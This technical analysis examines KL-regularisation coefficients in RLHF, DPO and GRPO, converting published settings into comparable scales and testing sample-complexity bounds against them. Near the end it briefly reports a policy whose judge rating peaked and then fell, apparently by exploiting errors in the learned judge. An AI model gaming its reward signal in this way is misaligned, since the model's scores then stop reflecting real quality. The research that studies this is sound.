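The table has no current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's only entry dates from 2022. None of the three appears to disclose the KL coefficient for its latest models, or even whether it trains them with a KL penalty. The evidence about present practice therefore comes from developers who release their models openly and from much smaller research experiments.

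### Learned reward models

InstructGPT's rewards are in Bradley–Terry units because OpenAI trained the reward model with a Bradley–Terry loss. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI subtracted a constant from the rewards so that human-written answers scored zero on average. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimal policy.

The paper doesn't give the reward range, but its figures on labeller agreement suggest the size of a typical reward gap between two answers. Two labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same gap, each labeller would have preferred the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. Dividing this gap by β = 0.02 gives about 81. The full range over all possible answers must be larger. If the range is 5, labellers prefer the best answer to the worst 99.3% of the time, and B/β is 250.

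Meta rescaled its rewards for Llama 2 by converting the reward model's outputs back to log-odds and then whitening them, which means shifting and scaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Llama 2* says this improves stability and balances the reward against the KL penalty. If the whitened scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. Taking the width of that range as B, so that B = 4, makes B/β about 400 for the smaller models and 800 for the larger ones.

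Whitening also means that the nominal coefficient is not in Bradley–Terry units. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 3, a nominal 0.005 is equivalent to 0.015 on the original scale. Applying a bound for comparisons therefore requires that standard deviation as well as β, because the factor $e^B$ depends on the original units.

### Verifiers

With a verifier, the reward range is known exactly. *Tulu 3* gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its developers chose the 10 from pilot experiments and did not tune it further. B/β is therefore 200 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 143 for the 70-billion one, the same ratios that coefficients of 0.005 and 0.007 would give with a 0/1 reward. An answer that doesn't end within the length limit gets −10, and counting that penalty doubles the reward range and therefore both ratios.

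With a 0/1 reward, the regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which also follows from the formula in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). At β = 0.001, that factor is $e^{1000}$, or about 10⁴³⁴. The optimal policy would almost always solve even a problem that the reference policy solves once in 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts.

No training run gets near that optimum. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so its odds of success increased about 19-fold. If all the problems were equally hard, the exact optimum would produce the same improvement at β = 0.34. The comparison is crude because problems differ in difficulty and these are test problems, not training problems. But 0.34 is so far above 0.001 that something other than the nominal penalty must have limited the change in the policy. The length of training and the model's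 ability to find correct answers are more likely limits.

### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the group of answers to that prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. In the objective in *DeepSeek-R1*, the KL penalty is outside this calculation. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) likewise writes the weight on each token as the advantage minus β times a KL term, so only the reward is normalised.

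Let s be the standard deviation. Division by s multiplies the gradient of the reward by 1/s and leaves the KL term alone:

$$\frac{1}{s}\nabla\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{s}\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta s\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The training direction is therefore the same as with the raw reward and a coefficient of βs. If a fraction p of answers to a prompt are correct, a 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). At a pass rate of 10% this is 0.3, so a nominal coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.0003, which raises B/β from 1,000 to about 3,300.

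The formula assumes that the group is large enough for its pass rate to match the true pass rate. With 16 answers per prompt, as in DeepSeek's training, the results differ from the formula's on hard prompts. The last column averages over the groups that a prompt can produce and ignores PPO-style clipping of the updates.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Coefficient on raw reward, very large groups | Coefficient on raw reward, groups of 16 |
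|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00050 | 0.00052 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.00030 | 0.00035 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.00010 | 0.00027 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.00026 |

At a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty acts. A group with one correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.24, not the 0.1 expected from a 1% pass rate. For groups of this size, the average coefficient can't fall below β/√15, or about 0.26β.

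Normalisation also makes the KL coefficient, measured on the raw-reward scale, vary between prompts and during training. As a prompt's pass rate p rises from 1% to 50%, this coefficient nearly doubles, and it falls again as p approaches 100%. With very large groups, the updates maximise 2·arcsin(√p) minus β times the KL divergence for each prompt, rather than p minus the same penalty. The fast-rate theorems assume a fixed reward and coefficient, so they don't strictly cover this training, but the converted coefficient is still useful for comparing magnitudes.

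Group normalisation makes GRPO coefficients comparable across reward scales. In *From Lossy to Verified*, a correct answer earns 2.5 more than a wrong one, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. If half the answers are correct and we ignore the smaller penalties, B/β is 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100, the same as for a 0/1 reward.

Small reward differences can grow in the same way. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* adds 0.1 to the reward for a properly formatted answer. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is badly formatted, the standard deviation is 0.033. A nominal coefficient of 0.001 would then be equivalent to 0.000033 on the raw reward scale. That study uses no KL penalty, but many GRPO runs combine a penalty with a format reward.

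PPO can normalise advantages without this effect. InstructGPT's version subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. Normalising the advantages, as Tülu 3 also does, then rescales reward and penalty together and leaves B/β unchanged. Nominal coefficients for PPO and GRPO are therefore hard to compare. Tülu 3's 0.05 corresponds to 0.005 with a 0/1 reward. OLMo 2's 0.1 for its 32-billion-parameter model, if it uses the standard form of GRPO, corresponds to about 0.03 at a pass rate of 10%. OLMo 2's coefficient is nominally twice Tülu 3's, but about six times as large after conversion.

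### DPO's implied reward

DPO has no separate reward, so there is no reward range B to look up. Rafailov and colleagues show that a trained policy π implies the reward β·log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$), up to a constant for each prompt. Dividing by β leaves the log-probability ratio, so the scaled reward range B/β is the spread of log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) over a prompt's responses. A developer could measure part of this spread by scoring a sample of responses with both π and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

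The DPO loss does not limit this spread. If one response wins every comparison in the dataset, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on how long training continues. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training converges, a response that beats its rival 99% of the time has an implied reward 4.6 higher. The log-ratio gap is then 46 at β = 0.1 and 460 at β = 0.01, the value used in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

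*Olmo 3* uses a length-normalised loss, which divides β by the number of tokens in the response before multiplying it by the log-ratio. Its β of 5 is nominally 50 times the usual DPO setting, but the coefficient on the whole response is 0.025 for a 200-token answer, 0.005 for 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 for 10,000, a plausible length for a model that writes out its reasoning. Because the coefficient varies with the response, the fast-rate theorems don't cover this loss either.

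The next table lists the conversions. The last column gives the coefficient that would produce the same B/β if rewards were between 0 and 1, as most of the theorems assume.

| Run | Assumption | B/β | Equivalent β for B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Pass rate of 10% | 33 | 0.03 |
| DPO at β = 0.1 | Reward range of 5 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Tülu 3 70B, verifier | Finished answers only | 143 | 0.007 |
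| Tülu 3 8B, verifier | Finished answers only | 200 | 0.005 |
| InstructGPT | Reward range of 5 | 250 | 0.004 |
| Llama 2 70B | Range of four standard deviations | 800 | 0.00125 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | Reward range of 5, 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pass rate of 10% | 3,300 | 0.0003 |

The two Tülu 3 rows are the most reliable because the reward values are public and no normalisation affects the calculation. The reward range of 5 is a guess, and doubling it would double B/β in those rows. Even so, no plausible range would bring B/β for these runs near 1, the value used in the greedy-sampling simulations described earlier.

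### Moving references and clipped penalties

The theorems also assume a fixed reference policy. DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so a run of 10,400 steps had 26 successive references. If each stretch of training reached its optimum, it would multiply its reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), and after i stretches the original probabilities would have been multiplied by exp(ir/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this fact to compare resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in stretch i. By that calculation, DeepSeek's final coefficient relative to the starting model would be 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

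The two procedures have the same optimum but don't produce the same model. In the paper's experiments, the schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. The authors suggest that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it reached in the previous stretch, whereas a smaller β doesn't. Since DeepSeek's 400-step stretches almost certainly ended far from their optima, 0.00004 is better read as a limiting case than as the strength of the penalty in that run.

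Clipping in the training code can weaken the penalty further. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled log-probability ratios and often clips them at a threshold τ to keep rare extreme samples from destabilising training. With τ = 10 and β = 0.02, the penalty on any response is capped at 0.2. Without clipping, a response that is $e^{50}$ times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy would incur a penalty of 1. Tang and colleagues show that the mismatch between the clipped and exact penalties doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

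### Training without a KL term

Fast-rate theorems do not apply to runs with β = 0, however much data they use. The inverse coefficient 1/β is infinite, the formula for the optimal policy is undefined, and the objective is just expected reward, for which the slow rate is the best possible in general.

Several recent projects train with a coefficient of zero, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, two openly published methods for training reasoning models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets the coefficient to zero, because earlier work found that the penalty can be harmful when the reward signal is exact. This is consistent with the view that the penalty protects against reward-model errors, since a reliable verifier makes few errors. With InstructGPT's learned reward model, by contrast, a coefficient of zero gave poor results.

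A method can use a reference policy even without a KL term. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero for its own method and to 0.001 for its GRPO baseline. The method's loss still uses the frozen base model as a reference, and it has a separate parameter, also called β, set to 0.1. This value could be mistaken for the KL coefficient.

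### How developers choose the coefficient

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT's KL coefficient β against human ratings of answers on a seven-point scale. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, also didn't stop the model from getting worse at standard language benchmarks, and it sharply reduced the reward. Mixing in further training on pretraining text did help, so the final objective contains a pretraining term that the theory leaves out.

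*Tulu 3* describes the broadest sweeps. For the verifier reward, the developers tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.01 on three tasks and down to 0.001 on grade-school mathematics, and looked at benchmark scores along with reward, KL divergence and response length. Lower coefficients let the policy move further from its starting point, which usually reduced the average benchmark score. (The final 0.07 for the larger model isn't among the values listed for any sweep.)

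Their sweep for length-normalised DPO shows how much the best coefficient depends on other settings. With three passes over the data and the same learning rate, the average score rose from 46.8 at β = 2 to 53.4 at β = 5, 55.2 at β = 10 and 55.7 at β = 15. Keeping β = 5 but making only one pass raised the score to 57.3, a larger gain than tripling β gave, and the developers chose that setting. *GroupDPO* (2026) shows a similar pattern on an Olmo 3 model. With an added likelihood term, average mathematics accuracy at an intermediate checkpoint was between 50.6% and 51.2% for every β from 2 to 15. At the final checkpoint, it ranged from 46.5% to 50.4%.

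The best β also depends on how far the developer can trust the reward model, and on the benchmark. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), performance dropped considerably as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up at smaller values with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on AlpacaEval were highest at the lowest coefficient shown, probably because GPT-4 supplied both the preferences used to train the reward models and the judgements on that benchmark.

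Other studies have used a second, stronger reward model as the judge. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose 0.02 and 0.03 after a minimal search because training at those values showed some improvement on such a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested an online version of DPO at five coefficients from 0.1 to 0.002. The judge's peak rating rose from 357 at 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Because the lowest coefficient tested gave the highest rating, the sweep doesn't show where a smaller one would start to do harm.

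Many projects don't tune β. The Olmo 3 developers varied the learning rate and the amount of data but kept β at 5. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* takes its 0.01 from another paper's best setting, and Rafailov and colleagues write that they did not meaningfully tune β for summarisation. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) follows earlier work in using 0.001, then compares it with GRPO's original default of 0.04. The smaller value was better on three of four measures, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. At 0.04 the model also went through about 200 steps of long, often nonsensical answers. This is only one comparison on a small dataset, so 0.001 may be popular more because researchers copy it from earlier work than because evidence supports it.

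Rafailov and colleagues come closest to judging models by the regularised objective. On a task of writing positive film reviews, they trained policies with DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence. However, they used the plot to compare algorithms, not to select a coefficient.

None of these reports uses the regularised objective to choose β, and doing so would make little sense because each β defines a different objective. The best achievable value, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, never falls as β decreases, so with perfect optimisation the comparison would always favour the smallest coefficient. The objective could be used to rank checkpoints from a single run, where β is fixed. But the Tülu 3 developers chose the checkpoint with the best results on their development benchmarks, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when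 to stop training Llama 2, without specifying the measure.

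## Evaluating the bounds at production settings

At the KL coefficients that developers report, the fast-rate formula is at best slightly better than the slow-rate one, and most published upper bounds guarantee nothing. This section works through three cases: InstructGPT's learned reward model at β = 0.02, the original DPO dialogue experiment at β = 0.1, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 0/1 verifier at β = 0.001.

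Let d be the number of reward values the data must determine separately, such as the weights of a linear reward model. This number replaces log N in the bounds. The calculations set to 1 every constant and logarithm that the theorems leave unspecified, so the results are order-of-magnitude estimates, not guarantees.

### Thresholds for the three settings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports using 33,000 prompts, not comparisons, for InstructGPT's reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons in total. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The effective number of independent comparisons lies somewhere between 33,000 and 1.19 million.

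The 256,000 rollouts from InstructGPT's PPO stage don't count towards this total. The reward model scored them, so they contain no new information about what labellers prefer.

| | InstructGPT | DPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Reward range B | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 1 |
| Data | 198,000–1.19 million comparisons | 170,000 comparisons | 5.3 million rollouts |
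| Crossover accuracy, as a share of B | 0.4% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Samples at the crossover, d/β² | 2,500·d | 100·d | 1,000,000·d |
| Largest d that the data can support | 79–475 | 1,700 | 5 |
| Two-stage burn-in, at best | 371,000·d² | 14,800·d² | 1,000,000·d² |
| Largest d that completes the burn-in | 0–1 | 3 | 2 |
| $e^{B/\beta}$ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

If each InstructGPT prompt counts as a single comparison, the data passes the threshold only when d is 13 or less. A linear reward model on top of a language model usually has thousands of weights.

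The burn-in grows as d² because it multiplies log N by the data coverage D², which is at least about d for a linear reward. For the two preference settings, it also contains $e^B$, or 148, from the upper bound for comparisons in Zhao and colleagues. They add that their assumption of a bounded reward doesn't hold for methods like DPO, so the DPO burn-in here assumes that the implied reward stays within a range of 5.

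The DeepSeek column uses the nominal coefficient. After GRPO's rescaling, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has a coefficient of about 0.0003, which raises the threshold to 11 million samples for each unit of d. The whole run would then be too short to estimate even one reward value to the crossover accuracy. This calculation assumes the verifier's scores are noisy, which they aren't, and a later part of this section corrects it.

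### Which bounds fail and which fall back

The next table applies the four tests from the first section with d = 1,000 and the largest data count in each setting. The reference policy can be up to B below optimal in all three settings, so a guarantee passes the first test only if it is smaller than B. The data test uses a target accuracy of 10% of B. The last test uses the reward the regularised optimum may lose relative to the top thousandth of reference answers, which is at most β·log 1,000.

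| Bound | Setting | Better than the reference policy? | Enough data? | Better than the slow rate? | Reward lost to the penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible fast rate, d/(βn) | InstructGPT | Yes, 0.042 | Yes | No, slow rate gives 0.029 | 3% of B | Falls back to the slow rate |
| Best possible fast rate, d/(βn) | DPO | Yes, 0.059 | Yes | Yes, slow rate gives 0.077 | 14% of B | Informative, narrowly |
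| Best possible fast rate, d/(βn) | Verifier | Yes, 0.19 | No, needs 10 million | No, slow rate gives 0.014 | 0.7% of B | Falls back to the slow rate |
| KL-UCB and KL-PCB, d²/(βn) | All three | No, 42, 59 and 189 | No, needs 20 million or more | No | As above | Fails outright |
| Two-stage sampling | All three | No guarantee before the burn-in | No, needs 15 billion or more | No | As above | Fails outright |
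| Greedy sampling, $e^{2B/\beta}$ | All three | No | No, needs over 10⁴³ | No | As above | Fails outright |

A bound that falls back to the slow rate is still useful. An error of 0.029 on a reward range of 5 would be excellent, but a learner would have the same guarantee without a KL penalty. Given the lower bounds, better proofs can't restore the fast rate in this regime in the worst case.

The outright failures, by contrast, depend on the particular theorem. For example, the greedy-sampling bound of Wu and colleagues uses a worst-case density ratio that is often far too large.

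DPO passes all the tests only because the constants are set to 1. The two-stage proof has a constant of about 2,300 in its main term, which would raise 0.059 to 135, and the lower-bound proof has a constant of 1/2048, which would reduce 0.059 to 0.00003. The theorems don't establish where the error lies between those two values.

Only the last test gets easier to pass as β shrinks. The fast rate is informative only for DPO, which is also the setting where the KL penalty can reduce reward the most.

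### Checking the verdict without knowing d

Nobody knows the effective d of a neural reward model, but the crossover can also be expressed as a size of reward error. In the two-response problem, it occurred when the error in the reward gap was about 4β. At β = 0.02 this is 0.08, the difference between a labeller preferring one answer 50% of the time and 52% of the time. At β = 0.1 it is 0.4, the difference between 50% and 60%.

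InstructGPT's reward models were much less accurate than that. In a cross-validation experiment, they predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. If reward gaps are normally distributed, the 72.6% agreement rate between labellers implies that a perfect reward model would predict about 80% of choices. A model that predicts only 72.4% must misestimate the gaps by about 1.7, or 85β.

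That is roughly 20 times the crossover error. If errors shrink as 1/√n, OpenAI would have needed about 450 times as many comparisons to reach the fast regime. A reward model of the same quality used at β = 0.1 would need about 18 times as many. The bell curve is a guess, but the conclusion for β = 0.02 would hold even if the estimate of 1.7 were five times too high. The DPO result is less certain, and this check suggests that its narrow pass in the table is too generous.

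Developers could make a similar check by measuring overfitting, since training loss and loss on new data are both easy to record. When a model with d free parameters fits n comparisons by maximum likelihood, its average loss on new data exceeds its training loss by about d/n. The condition n > d/β² therefore requires this difference to be smaller than β², which is 0.0004 at β = 0.02 and 0.01 at β = 0.1. OpenAI made only one pass over its comparisons because further passes caused "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". An obvious deterioration was probably larger than 0.0004, but this is only suggestive because a single pass overfits less than several.

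### What would reverse the verdict

The fast rate becomes the better one when β exceeds √(d/n). For d = 1,000, this threshold is 0.077 for DPO, 0.014 for the verifier if its scores had ordinary label noise, and 0.029 for InstructGPT with the most generous count of comparisons. InstructGPT's β is close to that threshold, but with 33,000 independent comparisons the threshold rises to 0.17.

The next table shows the largest d for which each dataset reaches the crossover after one assumption changes.

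| Assumption | InstructGPT | DPO | Verifier, read as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, largest data count | 475 | 1,700 | 5 |
| One sample per prompt | 13 | 1,700 | 0 |
| β ten times larger | 47,500 | 170,000 | 530 |
| β ten times smaller | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Offline data with coverage C = 10 | 47 | 170 | 0 |
| Factor $e^B$ applies, B = 2 | 64 | 230 | Not applicable |
| Factor $e^B$ applies, B = 5 | 3 | 11 | Not applicable |
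| Factor $e^B$ applies, B = 10 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

The coefficient matters most because it is squared. Increasing it tenfold would put InstructGPT well inside the fast regime for d = 1,000, but coefficients of around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best in OpenAI's tests. For the verifier, even β = 0.01 would be too small to reach the fast regime at d = 1,000. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model has an equivalent coefficient of about 0.03, and with 5.3 million noisy ratings at that value, the fast regime would extend to a d of nearly 4,800.

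The reward range matters only if the factor $e^B$ is necessary. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound doesn't contain it, so the true limit on d for a reward range of 5 could be between 3 and 475 for InstructGPT, and between 11 and 1,700 for DPO. The effect of coverage is more certain, because DPO learns from a fixed dataset, where some problems with coverage C require C times as many samples. With C = 10, the DPO result at d = 1,000 changes from "informative" to "falling back".

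At the other extreme, suppose that rewards for different prompts were unrelated. InstructGPT's rankings would then involve at least three unknown gaps for each of 33,000 prompts, so d would be at least 99,000, and reaching the crossover would take about 250 million comparisons. Ji and colleagues prove their threshold for a single list of unrelated responses, and applying it to each prompt separately gives requirements of this kind.

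### Typical prompts may be easier than the worst case

All these thresholds describe the hardest problems, in which the differences in reward are just large enough to matter but too small to detect. Most real pairs of answers may be easier. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* derives the exact error of its estimator for large samples. For a choice between two actions, this error contains the product of their probabilities under the optimal policy, which shrinks exponentially as the gap between their rewards grows relative to β. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1.6 and β = 0.02, the product is about 10⁻³⁵, so a small error in estimating those rewards has almost no effect.

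Suppose many prompts each have two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with reward gaps spread evenly between 0 and 5. If the learner estimates each gap with a standard error of s, its average loss is s²/20, whatever the coefficient β. A smaller β increases the loss from mistakes on close pairs, but it also means fewer pairs count as close, and the two effects cancel. For s = 0.1, the average loss is 0.0005. In the worst case at β = 0.02, where every gap is 0.1 and the learner can't tell which answer is better, the loss is 0.036, about 70 times as much.

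Because s² falls as 1/n, the average loss in this example follows a 1/ε rate even with no KL penalty. The same paper mentions earlier work that proves fast rates without regularisation under margin conditions, which limit how often the best options are nearly tied. A developer who saw error falling as 1/n therefore couldn't attribute that rate to the KL penalty without comparing several coefficients. The example assumes that the gaps are spread out, but answers sampled from a well-trained model may be much closer in quality, which would bring the problem nearer to the worst case.

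### A verifier has no label noise

The threshold d/β² is the number of samples needed to average out noise in the ratings. A deterministic verifier has no such noise, since checking the same answer twice gives the same score. If d answers had unrelated rewards, checking each answer once would determine all of them. At β = 0.001, the formula for noisy ratings gives a million times as many samples.

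*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for problems where the randomness is in the transitions. The leading error term, which is proportional to 1/(βn), contains the variance of the transitions, so it vanishes when they are deterministic, and the error then falls faster than 1/n. This result assumes a finite problem in which the learner can sample every state and action. A language model has to answer prompts it never saw in training, so it still needs data to generalise.

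#### What the samples buy

Suppose one of N candidate rules correctly says which answers are right, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with all n independent checks. With probability at least 1 − p, the chosen rule misjudges at most a fraction log(N/p)/n of new prompt–answer pairs drawn from the same distribution. Each misjudgement is an error of 1, so the average absolute error equals the average squared error, and both fall as 1/n.

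With a perfect verifier, the older slow-rate argument, which relied on the average absolute error, therefore bounds the loss by

$$\frac{2C\log(N/p)}{n},$$

where C limits how much more likely the optimal and learned policies make any answer than the policy that generated the data. This is a 1/ε rate without β, and it holds even when β = 0. With log(N/p) = 1,000, C = 10 and 5.3 million independent checks, the bound is 0.004. The usual fast-rate formula with the same coverage gives 1.9 at β = 0.001, which is larger than the reward range. For a reliable verifier, the factor 1/β therefore reflects an analysis designed for noisy labels.

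DeepSeek's checks weren't independent, because the model produced 16 rollouts for each prompt. The run covered at most about 330,000 different prompts. Counting each prompt once is a more cautious measure of the run's data than counting every rollout, and it raises the bound to 0.06.

Tang and colleagues separate these two sources of error for a simpler task, estimating the objective value of a fixed policy from K answers to each of n prompts. The error from sampling prompts falls as 1/√n however many answers there are, while the error from sampling answers falls as 1/√(nK). With 330,000 prompts, 16 answers each, β = 0.001 and log-ratios clipped at 10, their bound with 95% confidence is 0.0033. Unlimited answers to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.0026. Both figures are larger than the crossover accuracy of 0.001, so this bound couldn't confirm that a policy had reached the fast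 regime. (A comparison of two policies on the same prompts could be more precise, because some of the error cancels.)

#### How far the trained model was from the optimum

A 0/1 reward also makes it possible to estimate suboptimality from published results. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the best achievable objective value at small β is about 1 − β·log(1/p). At β = 0.001, this is 0.986 even for a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached an accuracy of 77.9% on AIME 2024, so its objective value after subtracting the KL penalty was at most 0.779. If the reference policy could solve every problem at least once in a million attempts, the model was at least 0.2, or 200β, below the optimum.

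This estimate uses test problems and ignores the format rewards, but neither is likely to matter because the margin is so large. By this measure, the run ended far from the accuracies at which a KL penalty speeds up learning. The gap also includes whatever the optimiser failed to learn from prompts it had already seen, which no sample-complexity bound covers.

### Evidence from language models

No published experiment on a language model appears to measure how regularised suboptimality falls with sample size at several values of β. The simulations that do so use small bandits and Markov decision processes.

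The nearest language-model experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trains Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two responses to each of 192 prompts, and a smaller judge model picks the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, rates the policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The paper repeats this at five KL coefficients, with up to about 88,000 pairs for each.

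| β | 1/β² | Largest d that 88,000 pairs can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 883 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 0 |

The peak rating was 765 points higher at β = 0.002 than at β = 0.1. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the large judge would prefer the policy trained at 0.002 almost 99% of the time. The best result therefore came at a coefficient where the worst-case theory gives no fast rate, even for the simplest reward model.

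However, these ratings can't confirm or refute the rate in a bound. They measure quality according to a judge and leave out the KL penalty. Each coefficient also has its own optimum, whose rating is unknown. The number of samples rises with the number of training steps, so their effects can't be separated. More data didn't consistently improve the rating either. With one trained judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors in the judge.

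Training loss would be a poor substitute for suboptimality. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at β = 0.01 and 0.02, and at 0.05 and 0.1, with learning rates proportional to 1/β. It records validation loss and KL divergence from the reference policy at successive checkpoints. It reports identical loss curves for different policies. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* varies β and the size of the reward model, but not the amount of data.

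Suboptimality is hard to measure directly with a learned reward, because the optimum's value depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference answers. At B/β = 250, a few answers too rare to appear in any realistic sample can dominate that average. A verifier avoids this problem, since the optimum's value can be calculated from the reference policy's pass rate on each prompt. Researchers could train on different numbers of prompts at several coefficients, subtract the KL penalty from the pass rate on new prompts, and plot how far the result falls below the optimum's value. They would have to add random errors to the verifier's scores to test the theorems for noisy labels, and train each run close to convergence so that optimisation error doesn't hide the effect of the data.
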